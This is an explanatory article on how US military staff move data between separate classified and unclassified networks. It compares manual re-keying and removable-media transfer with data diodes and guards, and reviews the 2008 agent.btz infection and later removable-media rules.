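# Re-keying and hand-carrying data between classified and unclassified computer systems

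## Separate networks and how people move data between them

The United States military keeps information of different classification levels on separate computer networks. A staff officer may work at two or three machines, each on its own network, with no approved way to send a file directly from one to another, so someone has to move the data by hand. They can read it on one screen and type it into the other system, which is called re-keying, or swivel-chair transfer, after the chair that turns between the two screens. Or they can copy a file to a disc or drive, carry it to the other machine and load it there, which is called removable-media transfer, or sneakernet.

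A security domain is a network or system that runs under one set of classification and access rules. The more highly classified of any two domains is the high side, and the other is the low side. A secret network is therefore the high side relative to an unclassified network and the low side relative to a top secret one.

### The three main networks

NIPRNet carries unclassified data. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on the Defense Department's shared networks gives its full name as Nonsecure Internet Protocol Router Network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which owns the routers, has also used "Unclassified but Sensitive" in place of "Nonsecure", which describes the contents better. In its fact sheet *Network Services (NS)*, DISA says NIPRNet is for combat support applications and provides access to the public internet, among other services.

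SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, offers much the same everyday services at the secret level. DISA's page *Secret IP* lists e-mail, web services and file transfer. The Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007) reproduces a Defense Department description of SIPRNet as the department's largest interoperable network for command and control, which means planning operations, tracking forces and passing orders. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, runs at the top secret level. Much of its intelligence is compartmented, so a reader needs specific permission as well as a clearance.

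CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, dates the formal classification levels of secret, confidential and restricted to March 1940, before the computers existed. It says the networks are isolated to protect the information on them, so that someone with an account on the unclassified network, or an intruder who gets into it from the internet, has no route to the secret one. But isolation also blocks people who are entitled to the information and need it to make a decision.

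Military staff usually need data from more than one network. Bernard Koelsch, an Army colonel, described where the data sits in a paper for the Army War College, *Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum* (2013). Command data and data on the use of force belong on SIPRNet, intelligence about the battlefield comes largely from JWICS, and logistics data is on NIPRNet. Planning a resupply convoy requires all three, because the stock list is on the unclassified network, the position and plans of the waiting unit are on the secret one, and a warning about the road may be on the top secret one. In practice, the planner has to combine these on the high side, because the secret and top secret material cannot be moved to a less classified network.

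There are more than three networks. The coalition in Afghanistan built a shared mission network with extensions to American, British and other national networks, and Koelsch names five separate networks for top secret intelligence alone. Without some way to reduce the number of desktops, service members had "piles of computer cases at their feet".

### Why nobody merged them

The alternative to separate networks is a single system that holds everything and shows each user only what that user's clearance allows. Engineers call this multilevel security, and the Defense Department has wanted it since the 1960s. Koelsch opens with a description of command networks split by classification in 1965, which any officer in 2013 would have recognised. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the department's research arm, formed a task force on the problem in 1967. By 1971, the council in charge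 of the worldwide command system was working toward a multilevel solution.

In 1972, James P. Anderson wrote a study of the Air Force's multilevel security needs that called for urgent research. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) credits the study with advancing the whole field, but says that many of the problems Anderson called current still plagued information systems 35 years later.

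Some multilevel systems did go into service. The Navy put one on the command ship *Mount Whitney* in 2001 and another on the *Blue Ridge* in 2003. According to Koelsch, they didn't spread mainly because of their cost. Labeling every item from every incoming feed with its classification takes an immense amount of engineering. The operating system and network have to be trustworthy enough to keep secrets from a user logged in to the same machine. The room has to meet the physical security rules for the most highly classified data in it, even if most of the people there look only at unclassified data. Koelsch thought this worth paying for at fixed headquarters with analysts who draw on many sources, but far too expensive for staff who need only an occasional item from another network. The reasons are also partly historical, since Koelsch traces the present layout to a 1958 ARPA scheme that physically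 segregated data by classification.

A cheaper arrangement shows a window from each network on one screen. This saves desk space and some turning between monitors, but it does not combine the data. A user who wants to put a number from the secret window alongside the unclassified ones still needs a way to transfer it between networks.

### What "air gap" means

Shirey defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where any logical connection is not automated, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". A logical connection is any route by which data gets from one system to the other, whatever carries it. In Shirey's example, two computers are on opposite sides of a room and a person carries a disk from one to the other. Data can therefore cross an air gap, although people often use the term as if it couldn't.

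So the definition of an air-gapped network includes manual transfer, but it doesn't specify how much data people move in or out.

The wording about physical connection in Shirey's first condition is a little dated. In October 2022, Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" to it. He was writing to a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies that issue websites' security certificates. Josefowitz (2022) replied, in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, that nobody should be able to overcome such a separation without physically handling something.

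The military networks do not fit the strict definition of an air gap well. Route Fifty's *New backbone pumps up DISN* (1997) described how the Defense Department gave up separate long-distance links for its classified and unclassified networks because duplicating them around the world cost too much. NIPRNet and SIPRNet each had their own routers but shared the circuits between them. Encryption keeps the traffic apart on a shared line, so for a clerk with two terminals the effect is the same as having separate cables. Some sites also have an approved automatic path, such as a guard (a system that checks each item against release rules before passing it) or a data diode (a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction). An air gap is therefore better defined by function, as a separation with no automatic connection, where data crosses only when a person moves it. Whether one exists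 depends on the site and the two systems. For example, a site may have a guard for position reports but no automatic path for the fuel spreadsheet.

### Re-keying, step by step

Route Fifty's *Joint Forces Command shares data across security levels* (2009) gives an example of re-keying in which a Navy watch officer might have to enter the same text message three times, on separate computers for the unclassified, secret and top secret networks.

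Each entry follows the same steps. Suppose a logistics clerk has to copy the details of a fuel delivery from an unclassified system into a secret one. The clerk finds the record, reads off the quantity, unit and arrival time, and remembers them or, if there are more than two or three items, writes them down. (When the data comes from the secret system, the note is a classified document, and someone has to lock it up or destroy it.) The clerk then turns to the other terminal. At some desks, the clerk instead presses a button on a switch that connects one keyboard and screen to several computers, which is quicker but makes it easier to lose track of which network is live. Coloured labels, green for unclassified and red for secret, help prevent this.

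The clerk then types the data into the receiving system, converting dates or quantities if that system uses a different format or unit. Finally, the clerk checks the entry. Comparing it with the paper note catches typing errors, but only comparing it with the original screen catches numbers the clerk misread when writing the note. The check is also the easiest step to skip on a busy watch, because the entry looks finished without it.

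The two records are not linked afterwards. If the delivery slips by six hours and the unclassified record is updated, the secret copy stays out of date until somebody notices and retypes it.

### Carrying discs, and a confusion of names

*Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016) is the most useful short account of removable-media transfer. Ross Arnold worked at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, an Army centre for weapons and software engineering. In April 2015 the Army assigned a software team there to analyse a national portal for logistics data, with the aim of feeding its data into the team's battlefield applications. Much of the portal's data came from unclassified networks, but the applications' databases would normally be on classified ones. The team's chief engineer searched the literature for ways to move data between the two and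 found three: manual transfer, a data diode and a guard.

Arnold's manual method uses only discs. Someone burns the unclassified data to a CD, DVD or other medium, then loads it by hand onto a machine on the classified network. This moves far more data at a time than re-keying, and a disc that burns properly holds an exact copy of the file. The typical mistakes are therefore picking an outdated file, leaving one out or loading the disc into the wrong system, rather than transposing digits.

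A disc can also carry things its bearer can't see, especially malicious software. Koelsch describes a directive from the military's network defence headquarters, since absorbed into Cyber Command, that restricted the use of removable media for transfers between domains. Koelsch accepted that the vulnerabilities were real but complained that staff got no reasonable alternative, only exceptions that allowed limited transfers by CD or DVD. Parts of the department were setting up kiosks to clean files during transfer, but these add a step and still require a disc or drive.

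Arnold calls the disc method both "swivel-chair" and "sneaker net". The second name is standard, but in computing "swivel-chair" usually means retyping data from one screen to another, with no disc involved. Readers will naturally take Arnold's remark that the swivel-chair method is prone to human error to be about typing, but it is about burning CDs, and Arnold reports nothing about retyping. It is safer to use "re-keying" and "swivel-chair transfer" for typing, and "removable-media transfer" and "sneakernet" for discs and drives.

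### Going down: the release review

Moving data up is easier. Unclassified data is allowed on a secret network, and the main worry is what else might come in with it. Moving data down could expose secret material to people without clearance, so a person first does a release review to check that the data is allowed on the lower network. In Arnold's description, a designated security officer does this before anyone declassifies the data or moves it to the unclassified network. The disc is otherwise used the same way in both directions.

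The number of human reviewers seems to vary. Network Computing's *Reason To Share* describes a Defense Department policy that requires two reviews before any document moves from one network domain to another, and a program that routed each document to the people authorised to approve it. CSIAC describes an Air Force guard that a site can configure for one human reviewer or two. An organisation can therefore automate the transfer and still have a person read what goes out.

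The reviewer must check more than classification markings, partly because a collection of items can need a higher classification than any single item in it, which Shirey defines as aggregation. For example, a table of forty supply ship sailing dates could reveal an operation even if each date alone is harmless. An officer who is unsure has an incentive to refuse, and Arnold reports that security officers do tend to hold back data that might well be unclassified, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

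The rules apply to the information, so a sentence retyped from a secret screen needs the same clearance as a file on a disc. But re-keying is harder to review than a disc, which the officer can inspect before the transfer. If someone reads from the high side and types straight into the low side without first writing out a draft, the officer has nothing to inspect until the words have crossed, and the typist may be the only reviewer.

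### What Arnold's report can support

Arnold wrote in 2016 that manual transfer, despite its drawbacks, was often the standard way to move data between networks. Arnold cites no source and gives no count of sites or transfers, so the claim rests on an Army engineer's knowledge of the Army's habits at the time. It is still believable. Koelsch, writing three years earlier from a different part of the service, said that removable media had proliferated for transfers between domains because the networks and systems had no built-in way to make them. Arnold also notes that where a data diode is used, staff go back to manual methods for one direction, because the diode passes data only in the other.

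Arnold also states that the manual method is time-consuming, prone to human error, insecure and lacking in procedural integrity. The only source given for this is Slay and Turnbull's *The Uses and Limitations of Unidirectional Network Bridges in a Secure Electronic Commerce Environment*, a 2004 paper presented at a conference in Plymouth, England. The paper is about data diodes in electronic commerce, and Arnold mostly uses it to explain how diodes work and where they fall short. On manual transfer, Arnold cites the paper's judgement but doesn't report how many transfers were observed, what share went wrong or how the method compared with an automatic path. Arnold's claim that the method "has been shown" to be insecure is therefore strongly worded for the evidence given.

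The judgement may well be right, since people who carry files on discs sometimes carry the wrong one, but it rests on one conference paper about a related subject, which Arnold applied to discs. That evidence can't provide a field error rate (the share of copied data fields that differ from the source) for a person typing from one screen to another.

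## The case for replacing manual transfer with an approved automatic path

Military system designers, DISA and the companies that sell the equipment are the strongest advocates of replacing manual transfer. They argue first that a computer copies every number exactly, applies the same release rule to every item, and can log what crossed, when, and under which rule. A clerk who retypes a fuel delivery usually leaves no such log, so if the quantity on the secret system later looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the clerk misread the screen or the unclassified record was already wrong.

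Software can also check that it copied a file correctly. The sending machine computes a checksum, a short number derived from every byte of the file, and the receiving machine computes it again from the copy. If the two numbers differ, the file changed during the transfer. An automatic path can also send updates, so the secret record doesn't go out of date when a hand delivery is late.

Automatic paths also carry far more data. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016) describes an organisation that ran 18 separate installations of ISSE, an Air Force guard, at seven sites. It replaced them with three shared systems, upgraded the software, and then moved more than a billion files a year, an average of about 32 a second. Staff could not have moved that many files by hand and would never have tried, so the figure doesn't measure the labour saved.

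"Cross-domain solution" is the military's general name for an approved system that gives access to security domains or moves data between them. In a 2024 briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Burhan Adam, who directs system security policy in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, gave the official reasons for using one: fewer accidental releases from classified networks, and fewer data spills, malware infections and thefts of data through removable media. In *Cross Domain Solutions & Multi Level Security* (2023), the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) adds that carrying data between domains on external storage slows its scientists' research, and that automation would remove the lag. Adam and AFRL are both describing discs and drives here, and neither gives numbers. AFRL also designs guards, so it has a product to promote.

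### Data diodes

The simplest automatic path is the one-way data diode. In a typical design, the sending half has a light source, the receiving half has a light sensor, and a single optical fibre joins them. The receiving half has no light source, so neither a programming mistake nor an attacker who controls all of its software can make it send anything back. If the diode points from an unclassified network up to a secret one, no secret data can leak down through it.

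But because a diode has no return path, the sender also never learns whether the data arrived. Most network software needs the receiver to confirm each batch of data, and the sender repeats any batch that goes unconfirmed. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, from the equipment supplier Owl Cyber Defense, describes the usual workaround, which is to end the exchange on the sending side and resume it on the receiving side. A server on the sending side accepts the file, sends the confirmations itself and pushes the data through the diode. A second server on the far side rebuilds the file and opens a new connection to the destination.

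A success message from the sending system means only that the file reached the first server. The same message would appear if the second server had a full disk or had lost part of the file. Engineers reduce this risk by sending files more than once, or by adding spare data from which the receiver can rebuild missing pieces. Numbering the files also lets the receiver detect a gap, but it can't request the missing file, so somebody has to do that by telephone or another approved path. This one-way design is also why, as Arnold observed, sites with a diode go back to manual methods for the other direction.

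A diode by itself also doesn't inspect the data it carries, so it will pass infected files upward. Sites that worry about malware need filters as well.

### One position report through a guard

A guard inspects the data it carries and can work in both directions. Suppose a secret tracking system holds the positions of supply ships, and an unclassified port-planning system needs one ship's position. The release rules allow the port to know where the ship is, but not which sensor found it.

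The tracking system first writes the report in a format both sides have agreed on, with separate fields for the ship's identifier, time, latitude, longitude, sensor and classification. Koelsch says the military's global command system already sends track data between domains in a standard message format. The guard receives the report through a module that handles the sender's network protocol.

The guard then checks the report's format against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and what each may contain. For example, a latitude must be a number between −90 and 90, and an unexpected field is grounds for rejection. This check catches garbled messages and leaves very little room to hide a malicious program. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* (2021), a fact sheet on the laboratory's newer guard, says engineers can add a filter for a new format by writing a schema, without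 changing code.

The guard then checks the report's classification label and looks up the rule for that flow, since the secret-to-unclassified route for ship positions will have different rules from a route that carries weather data upward. Here, the rule allows a secret position report only if the sensor field is removed.

The filters delete the sensor field and search any remaining text for "dirty words", which are listed words or phrases that must not reach the lower network. The guard can then regrade the report, changing its label to suit the receiving domain. In the master's thesis *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (2020), Navy lieutenant Ashley Mannix gives Radiant Mercury as an example of a guard that removes sensitive content from formatted data and downgrades it automatically.

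If a check fails, the report stays on the secret side and the guard logs the failure. Otherwise, the guard releases the report and logs the transfer. Other software on the unclassified side then converts the report into the layout of the port's database, and the planner sees the ship on a map without anyone having typed anything.

### Free text and files without labels

This works for a position report because every field has a known meaning. Guards handle ordinary prose much less well. The sentence "she will be back at the usual place on Thursday" could give away a port call without containing any word on the guard's list. A harmless notice that a meeting room is not approved for secret discussions might be blocked because it contains "secret". Adding words to the list catches more leaks but also blocks more harmless messages.

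Mannix says people are still typically required, even where a guard can regrade some items automatically. Aggregation is one reason, because a filter that checks the sailing dates in a table one at a time can approve every date and miss what the whole table reveals.

Office documents add a second problem because they can contain comments, earlier edits, pictures and whole embedded spreadsheets. Modern guards such as X-ARBITOR can deal with some of this. It accepts Microsoft Office and PDF files and takes apart the objects inside them, including objects nested within other objects. But this doesn't reveal whether the contents are classified. Mannix points out that neither Windows nor the popular Microsoft and Adobe programs enforce security labels. An author can save a secret briefing with "UNCLASSIFIED" typed at the top, or with no label at all.

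X-ARBITOR therefore includes a function for human review. For documents, a realistic form of automation would have the guard carry, scan and log each file while a person still reads the text. Koelsch similarly considered designing systems around guards suitable for large amounts of structured data. For everything else that is not urgent, Koelsch proposed extending the Automated Message Handling System, which already delivered official messages between domains according to their labels, to carry files too. This would remove the need for discs, and two people could review each package before it crossed.

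### Koelsch: the fault lies in the original design

Koelsch thought the biggest deficiency was that designers fail to state that a system's data will have to cross domains, so better guards would not be enough.

When a tracking system is installed separately on NIPRNet and SIPRNet, each copy works on its own, but combining their tracks on one map requires a guard. The unclassified side also has to send its events in a format the guard accepts, and the secret copy needs software to convert the guard's output. If users on both networks need a map, the two copies also need a way to keep their databases synchronized. Buying a guard won't supply these other parts if nobody asked for them at the start.

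Koelsch blames the certification rules for the omission. The Joint Staff's instruction on interoperability did not require designers to declare exchanges between copies of the same system on different domains, and design documents tended to show cross-domain exchanges only between different systems. A program could therefore meet the requirements on paper even though its two copies could not communicate. Its managers would probably put off the link until after the system entered service, or rely on another system to provide it. Koelsch calls the result an "island of excellence in the security domain sea", and staff are left to carry data between the domains.

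The Army's battle command software is the best example in the paper. Version 6.4, released in 2004, gave the Army's applications much better shared data formats, after the Army's chief of staff had made interoperability with other services and coalition partners a priority. But it still had no way to send the data to another domain. Command Post of the Future, a planning tool, worked well with other land systems but had the same gap. By contrast, designers built the message handling system to cross domains because it could not do its job otherwise.

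These are selected cases, and Koelsch doesn't say how many programs left the requirement out. The explanation is still convincing, because a program manager with a fixed budget has little reason to pay for something that certification doesn't require. If it is right, a site could install an excellent guard and still need clerks to retype data, because the systems on either side can't produce or accept messages the guard can process.

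### Cost and approval, then and now

In 2013, Koelsch put the cost of buying and fielding a large cross-domain solution at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Designing and certifying one took so much work that all but the largest technology companies stayed out of the market. For links at secret and below, a Defense Department working group decided whether to approve them using nine National Security Agency (NSA) requirements and a set of risk criteria. Links to top secret networks followed separate intelligence rules. After approval, the organisation had to pay to connect the solution to its own systems, and usually kept contractors on hand to maintain it and adjust its rules. An office that needed one fuel spreadsheet a week could hardly justify this expense and effort, so retyping the numbers was a reasonable choice for it, if not for the military as a whole.

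Policy has since moved toward Koelsch's position. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), an organisation should identify a need to cross domains as early as possible in a system's development, and must use a shared service if one meets the need. A new customer can join a shared service without further approval if the service needs no changes. In urgent cases, officials can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours. The policy still allows transfers by removable media, but only by designated people under a program that a senior official has authorised.

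The security requirements have become stricter. An office within the NSA now maintains them for the whole government, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Its standards are called Raise the Bar. Green Hills Software, a vendor, says that they were first published in 2018 and that a White House memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report progress toward meeting them. Owl Cyber Defense welcomes the change in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* but warns customers to expect more complex designs, effects on cost and performance, and fewer suppliers.

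According to Adam's briefing, developing a completely new guard takes two to five years or more and costs millions of dollars. Koelsch's figure is for buying and installing a product, so the difference between the two doesn't show that prices have risen. Adam recommends buying from the approved list, which most likely already has something suitable.

Approval is still slow for anyone whose needs are unusual. Mannix found that two review bodies examine a proposed solution at several stages, which can slow adoption. AFRL complains that its approvals have to come from outside the laboratory. In January 2025, the U.S. Army's chief information officer acknowledged in the *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* that existing processes had weakened the Army's ability to approve and deliver these systems quickly. Under the policy, the Army rents transfer services from commercial cloud providers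 through a single Army agency, and units that want something else need a waiver. The policy covers neither top secret compartmented networks nor guards that units run on their own premises or in the field.

### DISA's Citadel service

DISA offers a recent example of an automatic path replacing transfer by disc. Citadel is part of the agency's service for teams that write and test military software. These teams work in what DISA calls a software factory, which has an unclassified side and a classified side, and they need to move data between the two.

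In June 2025, Will Mohseni of DISA announced that the agency had approval to use an Amazon Web Services cross-domain solution inside Citadel. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) says that transfers between domains had often required "cumbersome" sneakernet methods such as burning CDs by hand. The new path carries the data electronically.

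Mohseni calls the new process faster but gives no times for either method. A CD takes minutes to burn, but finding an authorised person, getting the contents reviewed and walking the disc across could take much longer. The announcement doesn't specify which of these steps remain, and it gives no figures for volume or errors. It does show that an agency at the centre of the military's networks still described disc-burning as a current problem in 2025 and obtained approval for an alternative. It isn't evidence about retyping, because it concerns the transfer of software packages, which people don't copy by keyboard.

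### The Everfox survey

The most recent figure for how common manual transfer is comes from Everfox, a company that sells automatic alternatives. Its February 2026 press release, *More Than Half of National Security Organizations Rely on Manual Processes*, reported that 53% of respondents still relied on manual processes to transfer sensitive data. The polling firm Censuswide had surveyed 500 security leaders and IT decision-makers in October 2025, half in the United States and half in Britain.

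Everfox recommends cross-domain solutions as part of the remedy, so it benefits if manual transfer looks widespread and dangerous. That doesn't make its 53% figure false, but the survey doesn't fully support the headline. The figure is a share of individual respondents, several of whom could work for the same organisation, and it could include someone whose organisation burns one disc a month. The respondents came from government, defence and critical services, a much wider group than military staff with two terminals on a desk.

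Williams (2026) notes in *Manual data transfers leave UK & US agencies exposed* that Everfox's survey report also doesn't break down the methods respondents use, and that manual transfer can include removable media and controlled file copying as well as retyping. The survey is decent evidence that people still move a good deal of sensitive data by hand, but it can't show how many of them re-key it or how often they make mistakes.

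### A guard can fail too

The main objection is that a guard is itself complex software, connected to both networks, that someone can attack or set up badly. Adam accepts much of this. The briefing calls cross-domain solutions high-value targets and lists threats from suppliers, malicious users and administrators, and accidental release. A guard also needs patches and active monitoring for as long as it runs. A mistake in its rules can do more damage than a clerk's mistake, because the guard repeats it on every message until somebody notices. When a shared guard breaks down, every organisation that depends on it loses its connection, a weakness that Gwin and Barrett acknowledge but consider minor.

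Designers reply that they expect attacks and build for them. Owl Cyber Defense says engineers should build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that breaking one does not open the whole path, and should leave no route around the checks. X-ARBITOR digitally signs its rules and enforces the order of its filters with cryptography, which makes it much harder for an intruder to change a rule or skip a check. A government-certified laboratory tests every feature of a new guard and any later changes, and the site has to renew its approval each year. The Defense Department also suggests considering two different products where data moves from unclassified to secret and then to top secret, since they are less likely to share a flaw.

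Supporters of an automatic path can also point out that manual transfer has many of the same weaknesses. A disc can carry malware, and a dishonest employee can fill one with secret files. When engineers find a bad rule in a guard, the log can help them trace the messages it affected, whereas an office that discovers a clerk's bad habit usually has no way to trace the old entries.

This is a good reply when the alternative is a disc and the data is formatted, because engineers can test a rule for position reports against thousands of examples before anyone relies on it. It is weaker for documents, because judging what a sentence reveals is hard. Adam's briefing also gives no count of spills or infections through guards to compare with those through discs, so the claim that guards are safer rests on how engineers design and test them. The security argument is weaker still against re-keying,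 because malware has almost no way across when a clerk reads a number off one screen and types it into another.

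## The case for keeping a person between the networks

When a clerk re-keys a delivery time into a secret system, the system receives only a few key presses from its own keyboard, without opening a file or reading a disc from the unclassified network. The security case for manual transfer rests mainly on this. Supporters can add that a person can decide whether to release something that no written rule covers.

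### What crosses when a clerk types

A file holds more than the words and numbers a reader sees. A spreadsheet can include macros, which are small programs that run inside the document. An attacker can also build a file without macros that exploits a fault in the program that opens it. A USB drive also has firmware, the software that runs the drive. If an attacker rewrites the firmware, the computer may recognise the drive as a keyboard and accept commands from it. Deleting every file on the drive won't remove the rewritten firmware.

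When a clerk re-keys a number from an unclassified machine into a secret system, malware on the unclassified machine does not cross with it. For the malware to get across, the clerk would have to type out its code somewhere the secret system would run it, and a clerk who expects a fuel quantity would probably notice.

Malware already on the classified system would also have difficulty getting secrets out. It could change the last digit of a quantity that a clerk is about to copy, as a signal to somebody who reads the unclassified record, but passing much information this way would take a very long time. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Stephen Walker of the Defense Department discussed a similar problem, in which programs on a shared computer could signal to each other through side effects such as how much disk space they used. He reported that one user decided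 to tolerate hidden channels about as fast as a teletype, on the assumption that physical security could control them, but not channels as fast as a line printer.

The case for keeping a person between the networks is strongest when each computer has its own keyboard. A shared keyboard switch is an electronic device connected to more than one network, so the site has to trust it.

An automatic path between networks requires far more trust in software than re-keying by clerks, which involves no transfer software to attack. Walker wrote that teams testing commercial operating systems had broken into every one they tried, and that failing to find another flaw would not prove there was none. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a survey for the Naval Research Laboratory, likewise knew of no serious attempt to break in that had failed. Engineers test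 modern guards much more thoroughly than anyone tested those systems, but failing to find a flaw still would not prove that a guard has none.

A person can use judgement when an unusual request falls outside an automated guard's rules. Suppose a flood cuts off a town, and a relief agency asks a military headquarters which bridges are still standing. The answer is in a secret report based on aerial photographs, but the guard has no rule for relief agencies, so it blocks the report. An officer could call the report's author, find out that the photographs are sensitive but the state of the bridges isn't, and type one sentence into an unclassified e-mail.

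Even Koelsch, who wanted to automate most transfers, left some decisions to people. In Koelsch's plan for extending the military's message system, foreign disclosure officers, who decide what other governments may see, could approve releases in normal operations, and commanders could approve them personally in an emergency.

### Official support for the view

The Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download*, guidance for companies that do classified work for the government, offers the clearest official support for keeping a person between the networks. A trusted download releases information from a computer at a lower classification than the computer's own. The agency explained that most contractors' classified systems can't distinguish information by its content, so everything on them is treated as classified at the system's level. Somebody who knows the subject and its classification rules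 has to make the distinction.

The agency calls only one way of moving data between the systems "SAFE". Someone prints the information, a knowledgeable user reviews the printout, and someone scans the pages into the other system. The agency says this eliminates the vulnerabilities of electronic media.

This procedure follows the same principle as re-keying, although nobody retypes anything, because the receiving system gets only what a person could see on the page. It covers only data moving from a higher classification to a lower one. Under the guidance, a reviewer may check as little as 20% of a large printout, so the word "SAFE" is a little too strong. The agency also permits some electronic transfers, with more precautions.

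Support for typing is mostly implied by practice. Since 2008 the US military has repeatedly restricted discs and drives but has not restricted typing, though it has not recommended re-keying as the safer method either. *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data* (Gjertsen, 2013), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, describes air gaps and manual review as the traditional way to manage flows between domains. This is evidence that the practice extended beyond the United States, but hardly an endorsement, because Gjertsen was proposing a more efficient alternative.

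### The 2008 infection

The best-known case of malware crossing between American military networks began in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a laptop at a US base in the Middle East. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the incident two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever*, he wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive. The code copied itself onto a network run by Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, and spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems.

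According to CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack United States DoD*, Lynn said in a speech in New York that the breach happened when someone used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. It was an ordinary removable-media transfer, except that the drive also carried a worm.

Security researchers called the worm agent.btz and considered it a version of an older worm, SillyFDC. The worm used the Windows autorun feature, which starts a program on a drive when someone plugs it in, so the user didn't have to open an infected file. According to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, the worm could scan a computer for data, open backdoors and send data through them to a remote server, depending on how its operator had configured it.

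The Pentagon named its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. Lynn called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers ever and said the operation marked a turning point in American cyberdefence (Associated Press, 2010). In November 2008, Strategic Command banned thumb drives and other flash media throughout the Defense Department.

It is much less clear whether any secrets got out. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, not that it had been. Brookings points out that SIPRNet and JWICS have only very limited connections to the public internet, so an intruder would have had trouble getting data out. The security company Symantec had given SillyFDC its lowest risk rating in 2007, and turning off autorun would have stopped it spreading. As the Brookings title suggests, some of the people involved doubted that a foreign spy service was behind it.

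The incident is therefore good evidence that removable media can infect a secret network, but poor evidence that the infection can then send secrets back to the attacker. If the person had retyped the data instead of carrying it on a thumb drive, the worm would have stayed on the unclassified side. Carrying the drive by hand did not stop the worm, because it ran without anyone reading or approving it. A person between the networks protects the receiving network only if they read everything that crosses.

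### Rules for discs and drives since 2008

The ban on flash media lasted until February 2010. Garamone (2010) reported in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* that Strategic Command then allowed limited use for essential missions, with priority for units in Afghanistan and Iraq. The command sent out small kits of hardware and software to scan and filter the drives. Each military service, agency and combatant command had to appoint officials to decide who could use the drives. Only drives the government had bought and inventoried were allowed, and auditors could check users at random.

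Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, expected some units not to go back to flash media after the ban, because they might decide that the other ways they had found to move data worked well enough. Garamone doesn't specify those methods. They could have included re-keying, but people were also free to burn CDs during the ban.

The restrictions tightened again that November, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning had leaked files from SIPRNet. The main concern was now people taking secrets out rather than malware getting in. Cyber Command ordered the military to disable writing to removable media by default on every SIPRNet machine. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010) gave users 8 December as the date the agency would do this. It defined removable media to include CDs, DVDs, memory cards, tapes and removable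 hard drives, but exempted backups unless someone intended to distribute them. To regain write access, an organisation had to name the people and machines that needed it and justify the need to the agency's executive director, the only person who could approve an exception.

The Air Force's version was harsher. UPI (2010) reported that Major General Richard Webber told airmen on 3 December to stop using removable media on all SIPRNet systems or risk a court-martial. According to CBS News, the Air Force admitted in the same order that users would have trouble transferring data, which could slow missions.

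The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy across the government, similarly advised other national security organisations to disable writing to removable media and to stop transfers unless an appropriate authority approved them. Contractors connected to SIPRNet also had to follow Cyber Command's order. The Defense Security Service's *DSS CTO 10-133 Guidance Checklist* required those without the military's monitoring software to record by hand which Windows machines they had locked.

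Disabling a machine's write function stops someone from copying secret files onto a disc, but the machine may still read discs, so an infected one from the unclassified side could do damage. Under a separate CNSS policy on removable media, programs on a disc or drive must not start automatically unless a security officer authorises it. Staff must also check, on a separate machine, that the disc or drive holds only the necessary files and no malware before they insert it into a national security system.

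The file-cleaning kiosks that Koelsch described in 2013 served a similar purpose, but each site had to install and manage its own. Koelsch also wrote that commanders often break the rules when the approved methods are too slow or unavailable. If so, a strict ban could leave a network less safe than a controlled exception would, because someone who uses a forbidden drive is unlikely to take it to a kiosk first.

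The Army later formalised the exceptions. *Removable Media Use on Army Networks* (ericskiff, 2018), a short blog post, summarises an Army Cyber Command order from October 2016. Writing to removable media required both a data transfer agent, a person authorised to make transfers, and an exception in the security software. The order applied to NIPRNet and SIPRNet, while Army intelligence had its own policy for JWICS. A personal blog isn't ideal evidence for an Army order, but the requirement fits the military's current rules.

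Those rules still follow a revised version of the 2010 order. Under a DISA security checklist item dated 4 December 2025, shown in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), write access must be off by default on all machines connected to SIPRNet. Sites may turn it on only through software that controls the computer's devices. A senior official responsible for the system must approve each person who transfers data from it, as well as written procedures for using removable media. The site's security manager must keep a list of the approved people. The checklist exempts only urgent, short-term operations where fixed facilities aren't available.

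The military has therefore kept people in charge of removable-media transfers, but far fewer of them than before 2008.

### Early guards with a human reviewer

The designers of the first guards also kept a person in the path, at least for data going down to the less classified system. Walker described a guard between two databases at different classification levels. A user on the low side sent a query up through the guard, and the high-side database produced a reply that might contain secrets. An operator or a program on the guard then removed the sensitive parts.

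The guard next showed the cleaned reply to a Security Watch Officer, who judged what it revealed and decided its classification. If the low side could receive material at that level, the guard sent the reply. Otherwise, the reply went back for more cleaning. The software ensured that no reply could bypass the officer.

By the following year, designers were working on several versions. According to Landwehr, the original was the ACCAT Guard, a Navy project that allowed for several operators, who monitored the queries going up and cleaned the replies. The LSI Guard was meant to do the same work on a smaller computer with one operator. Neither was ready for operational use in 1981, although the ACCAT team had built a prototype.

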